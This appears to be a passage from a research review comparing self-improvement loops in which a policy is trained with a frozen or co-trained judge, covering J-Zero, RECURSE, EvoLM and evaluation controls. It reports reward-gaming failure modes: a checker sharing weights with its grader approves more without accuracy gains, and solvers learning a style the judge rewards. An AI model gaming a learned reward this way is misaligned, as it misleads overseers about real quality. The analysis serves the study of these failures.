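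Both kinds of label rest on assumptions that can fail. Claude Opus 4.8, which took no part in training, agreed with 87.9% of the solver-over-challenger labels in the first round and about 66% later, when the tasks had become hard for both models. It agreed with only 21.1% of the combined-answer labels in the first round and fewer than half until round four, but eventually with 70% to 80%. The judge trained on equal numbers of each kind, so if Claude's verdicts were right, only about 54% of the first-round labels were correct, ignoring ties, which is barely better than chance.

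The wrong labels came from overestimating what the solver could do, not from the judge's existing preferences, so the judge was not just repeating its own mistakes. The loop still has no outside check on the assumptions behind the labels. If combined answers share a style, the judge can learn to reward that style, and the solver can then learn to produce it.

With a trained judge, Qwen3-4B-Base improved through all ten rounds. Its average rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on benchmarks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. With a frozen judge, scores rose similarly for three rounds and then levelled off, ending 1.66 and 4.44 points lower, respectively. Training with the frozen judge therefore produced about four-fifths of the gain on checkable tasks and three-fifths on open-ended ones.

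| Judge size | Checkable tasks, frozen → trained judge | Open-ended tasks, frozen → trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 52.72 → 54.38 | 16.37 → 20.81 |
| 3B | 52.06 → 52.62 | 19.58 → 22.33 |

On open-ended tasks, the frozen 3B judge led to a score 3.2 points higher than the frozen 8B judge from the same family did. *J-Zero* attributes the plateau to the frozen judge's limited ability, but if that were the whole explanation, the smaller judge should have led to a lower plateau. The 3.2-point difference is nearly as large as the effect of training the 8B judge, and without a measure of variation across seeds, it is unclear how much of either is noise.

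Training stopped once the average score on either group of benchmarks began to fall, and the last checkpoint before the fall became the result. Scores therefore almost necessarily rise up to that checkpoint. A more informative finding is that J-Zero kept improving for ten rounds, while two earlier methods, R-Zero and G-Zero, peaked at round two. The reported scores are probably somewhat too high, because they come from the same benchmarks used to select the checkpoints.

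The loop began without any task data, but it did start with outside preferences, because its judge was Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model trained on curated preferences. Before the loop, the judge ranked 92.6% of pairs correctly on RM-Bench, a test of reward models. After ten rounds, it ranked 94.0% correctly. Most of the improvement was on pairs in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style, where accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%.

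The judge took 8 training steps for every 15 of the policy's, at constant learning rates, so it never met the two-timescale theorem's requirement that it slow down relative to the policy. Ten rounds without a decline are encouraging but give little evidence of where the loop would settle. The gains were also much smaller for another policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones.

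### A grader checked by its own copy

*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, trained a model to grade answers. For each criterion in a rubric, the grader explains its reasoning and writes YES or NO. A second copy of the model, the checker, reads the reasoning and supplies the reward, so the grader is the policy in this loop and the checker is the judge. After every training step, the checker receives the grader's latest weights.

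At first, the checker also wrote YES or NO for each criterion, to mark whether the grader had judged it correctly. With this format, training that made the grader more likely to write YES also made the checker more likely to approve, whether or not the grading had improved. Liu and colleagues reduced this effect by having the checker give a single score from 0 to 4 instead. The table shows the change between steps 10 and 100.

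| Checker's output | Share of YES verdicts | Reward | Grader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES or NO | 0.730 → 0.791 | 0.465 → 0.698 | 0.729 → 0.730 |
| Score from 0 to 4 | 0.707 → 0.695 | 0.484 → 0.656 | 0.724 → 0.787 |

The reward rose more with the shared format, but accuracy hardly changed. This is a measured case of the leniency Dash and colleagues warned about in models that share weights with their verifier. The new format removes one way this leniency can arise, but the grader and checker still share all their weights.

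Liu and colleagues then compared the synchronised checker with a frozen copy of the starting model and with a larger outside model, Qwen3.6-27B. The grader was Qwen3.5-9B. In each pair of numbers, the first is from the run's peak checkpoint and the second is from the end of training.

| Checker | Hard criteria (%) | RubricBench (%) | HealthBench (%) | CheckEval (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
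| None (untrained grader) | 60.8 | 76.0 | 82.5 | 0.422 |
| Synchronised | 73.7 / 75.9 | 79.1 / 77.8 | 85.9 / 82.9 | 0.441 / 0.345 |
| Frozen | 62.7 / 61.3 | 76.5 / 77.8 | 85.0 / 76.0 | 0.442 / 0.454 |
| Outside 27B | 73.1 / 72.4 | 79.9 / 79.4 | 79.8 / 79.7 | 0.471 / 0.459 |

The synchronised checker beat the frozen one by 11 points at the peak on the hard criteria, which resemble the training data. Its lead was much smaller on HealthBench, which covers medical answers, and on RubricBench, which tests the ability to pick the better of two answers. It had no lead on CheckEval, which compares grades of summaries with human ratings. The outside checker did better than the synchronised one on RubricBench and CheckEval, but worse on HealthBench.

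The synchronised run also got worse after its peak at step 130. By the end of the run at step 200, accuracy on the hard criteria had risen by 2.2 points, but accuracy on the full set of criteria for the same prompts had fallen from 95.3% to 89.7%, and the correlation on CheckEval had dropped below that of the untrained grader. A developer who watched only the hard criteria would have kept training. The decline was milder for Gemma-4-E4B and for a 27-billion-parameter grader, though the latter trained for only 75 steps and with a KL penalty that the other two lacked.

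### The stopping index

To decide when to stop, Liu and colleagues used 100 examples with human-verified labels and computed

V = [A + 2(1 − e)] / 3.

A is the grader's accuracy, and e is the checker's average error as a fraction of its four-point scale. The error counts double because training depends on differences between the checker's scores, and a difference can be wrong by as much as the sum of the two scores' errors.

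At step 130, the grader's accuracy was 0.737 and the checker's average error was 1.03 points, which gives an index of about 0.74. At step 200, accuracy had risen to 0.759, but the error had grown to 1.32 points and the index was about 0.70. The index therefore shows a decline that is not visible in accuracy on the hard criteria. It is also noisy with only 100 examples, and its 95% interval at step 130 runs from 0.685 to 0.797. Because the doubled error is an upper bound, the index can also fall when no advantage has changed, as it would if the checker began scoring every answer one point higher.

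For the 9B grader, the checkpoint with the highest index scored an average of 1.2 points below the run's best result on each of four outside benchmarks. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the hard criteria scored 5.4 points below. For Gemma, both measures were highest at step 160, so the evidence that the index is better than accuracy for choosing a checkpoint comes from a single run.

The human-verified labels never enter the reward, but they are used to select the final model, and they limited the damage from drift only by ending the run. Checking every ten steps over 200 steps gives 20 checkpoints to choose from, so the selection can convey at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. That is far too little to correct individual grading errors, but in this run it determined whether the final grader was better or worse than the untrained one on CheckEval.

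### Four other designs

Other loops differ in which parts they train and in how they label examples for the judge. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) alternates between training a model to verify mathematical proofs and using the verifier to improve the model's proof writing. A further check, called meta-verification, reduces the number of nonexistent faults the verifier reports. The table compares this design with DynamicRubric, EvoLM (Li and colleagues) and Mutual-Taught (Shi and colleagues).

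| Method | What is trained | What stays frozen | Labels for the judge | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM | One 8B model that writes answers and rubrics | A 1.7B model that applies the rubrics | Later answers ranked above earlier ones | 50 steps per role in turn, for 500 policy steps |
| DynamicRubric | The policy and a rubric writer | The verifier that applies the rubrics | Answers ranked in advance, plus a reward for splitting current answers | Rubric writer, then policy, in each round |
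| Mutual-Taught | The policy and a separate reward model | Neither model | New policy's answers ranked above the old policy's | Two policy updates with one judge update between them |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Proof writing and verification | Neither role | For harder proofs, automatic labels from extra verification | Verification and proof writing in turn |

EvoLM has the same weakness as Mutual-Taught's labels. Both rank the policy's later answers above its earlier ones, so if the policy develops a bad behavior, the judge learns to prefer it. DynamicRubric's ranked answers do not change with the policy, so they can still correct the judge in that case.

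Mutual-Taught reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 54.1% after two policy updates, compared with 43.4% after two rounds of iterative DPO. But nearly half of this 10.7-point lead existed before Shi and colleagues retrained the judge, since Mutual-Taught was already ahead by 38.4% to 33.6% after the first policy update. That early lead may come from their keeping the checkpoint that the current judge most often prefers to the previous policy. The experiment also provides little evidence about repeated judge updates, because it included only one.

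### A better judge or a changing one

In most of these experiments, the frozen judge is the original, untrained one. A trained judge can beat it by being better in general or by adapting as the policy changes, and only the second advantage requires the judge to change during the run. To separate these two advantages, one can train the judge first, freeze it, and then train the policy.

Li and colleagues tested EvoLM with two kinds of label that do not need a changing policy. In the first, the model predicts which question an answer addresses and answers that predicted question, and the second answer is labeled worse. In the second, an answer written with a rubric is labeled better than one written without it. The table shows the policy's average score on twelve benchmarks with each of these labels and with labels that rank later answers above earlier ones.

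| When the rubric writer was trained | Guessed question | Rubric in view | Later over earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy, then frozen | 68.0 | 68.3 | not possible |
| In alternation with the policy | 68.6 | 68.6 | 69.3 |

With the same kind of label, updating the rubrics during the run added 0.6 and 0.3 points. The headline advantage of 1.0 to 1.3 points also includes the effect of better labels, which only a changing policy can supply. Li and colleagues describe a mixture of all three kinds of label as their default, but it scored 67.8 in their ablations, below both frozen versions.

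Other design choices make differences at least this large. Li and colleagues ran 18 more variants of alternating training with the same policy model, changing the reward, the schedule, the labels or the size of the frozen scorer. These variants averaged 68.3, the same as the better frozen version, though some deliberately left out useful parts. The main configuration was best or joint best in five of the six groups, as one would expect if Li and colleagues had used benchmark scores to choose its settings.

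Another version of the study, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, used a pass/fail reward for the rubrics. Alternating training again did better than frozen rubrics, scoring 69.5 compared with 68.4 to 68.7. But with a 0.6-billion-parameter scorer, the policy scored 70.0 in that version and 67.9 in the other. This 2.1-point gap is larger than the gap between trained and frozen rubrics in either version.

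Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, did better with frozen rubric writers. It scored 43.8 when it developed its own rubrics during training, 46.9 with rubrics from the trained and then frozen Qwen3-8B rubric writer, and 45.7 with rubrics from a prompted GPT-4.1. The frozen rubric writers were stronger models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing, but it suggests that a weak model gains more from a good fixed judge than from one that adapts along with it.

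The choice of frozen judge also affects the policy. Skywork-RM-V2, from the same family as J-Zero's judge, ranked 86.4% of RewardBench 2 pairs correctly, more than any of the rubric writers (EvoLM ranked 46.0% correctly). But as a frozen reward for Qwen3-8B, it produced the weakest policy in the study, which scored 59.7. Frozen rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B produced a policy that scored 67.5. This 7.8-point difference between the two frozen judges is several times the effect of co-training.

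Two smaller comparisons suggest that a better judge helps, but they do not show that it must keep changing. *JET* (2026) describes a judge, partly written as code, that scores the work of AI agents. Updating the judge cut its prediction error on partly completed tasks by about a quarter, although the original rubric remained more accurate on complete failures. The updated code did equally well without any fresh assessment from a language model, so fixed rules could capture the improvement. Liu and colleagues froze their trained grader and used it to label preference pairs for a 27-billion-parameter policy. The policy's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose from 80.9 to 81.5 with these labels but fell to 79.0 with labels from the untrained grader.

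### Matched budgets, null controls and reruns

Updating the judge also adds computation and gives more chances to select a good result. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined how often studies of self-improving systems control for such effects in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. They coded 114 studies from October 2026 or earlier, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 37% compared the loop with an alternative at a matched budget, 19% included a null control such as shuffled feedback, and 22% evaluated two or more reruns of the whole loop.

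An AI assistant proposed most of the codes, and human checks of a random sample found many errors, so the exact figures are uncertain. In the 29 checked studies, the shares were 34%, 28% and 14%, but reruns are rare by either count.

Two training runs can use the same number of policy steps and still have different total budgets. J-Zero's updated judge required extra answers to label and eight more training steps per round than its frozen one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also rated RECURSE's comparison of checkers as only partly matched. *LegalEvolver* (2026), which trains a model to predict court judgments, kept the data, training steps and settings the same. Its updated rubrics did consistently better than its original ones, so extra policy training cannot explain the gain. But the frozen rubrics were again the untrained ones, so the comparison does not show that the rubrics had to keep changing.

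A null control would train the judge on the same pairs of answers with the labels shuffled. If the policy improved just as much, the content of the labels could not be the reason for the improvement. The reported variants of J-Zero each remove one kind of label, which lowers the overall score by 1.0 or 1.6 points, but none uses shuffled labels.

Selecting the best checkpoint can make one of two equally good methods look better. Suppose each checkpoint's measured score has independent noise with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten equally good checkpoints will then look about 1.5 points too good, and the best of three about 0.8, so the longer run would gain roughly 0.7 points over the shorter one from luck alone. J-Zero's difference on checkable tasks was 1.66 points, but its stopping rule does not simply pick the best checkpoint, so this calculation only indicates the scale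 of the effect.

The final evaluation can also share the judge's errors. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system that evolves a proof writer together with a grader. Its proof writer beat a human-engineered baseline when its own grader was on the evaluation panel, but scored 4.03 against the baseline's 4.08 when that grader was left out. J-Zero used unrelated models to score open-ended answers. This is safer, but those models may share some of its judge's preferences. No study in this group reports the hidden-label test that Zhou applied to self-rewarding, with the judge's false positives counted on the policy's own answers before and after training.

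A cleaner experiment would start several policies from the same checkpoint and train them on the same budget. Some would train with the original judge, some with the finished judge frozen from the start, and some with a judge that keeps changing. If the frozen finished judge worked as well as the changing one, the finished judge's quality would explain the gain. If the changing judge worked better, updating the judge along with the policy would have a benefit beyond the finished judge's quality. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, detecting a difference of 1.66 points with 80% probability takes about six runs per condition, and detecting a difference of one point takes about 16.
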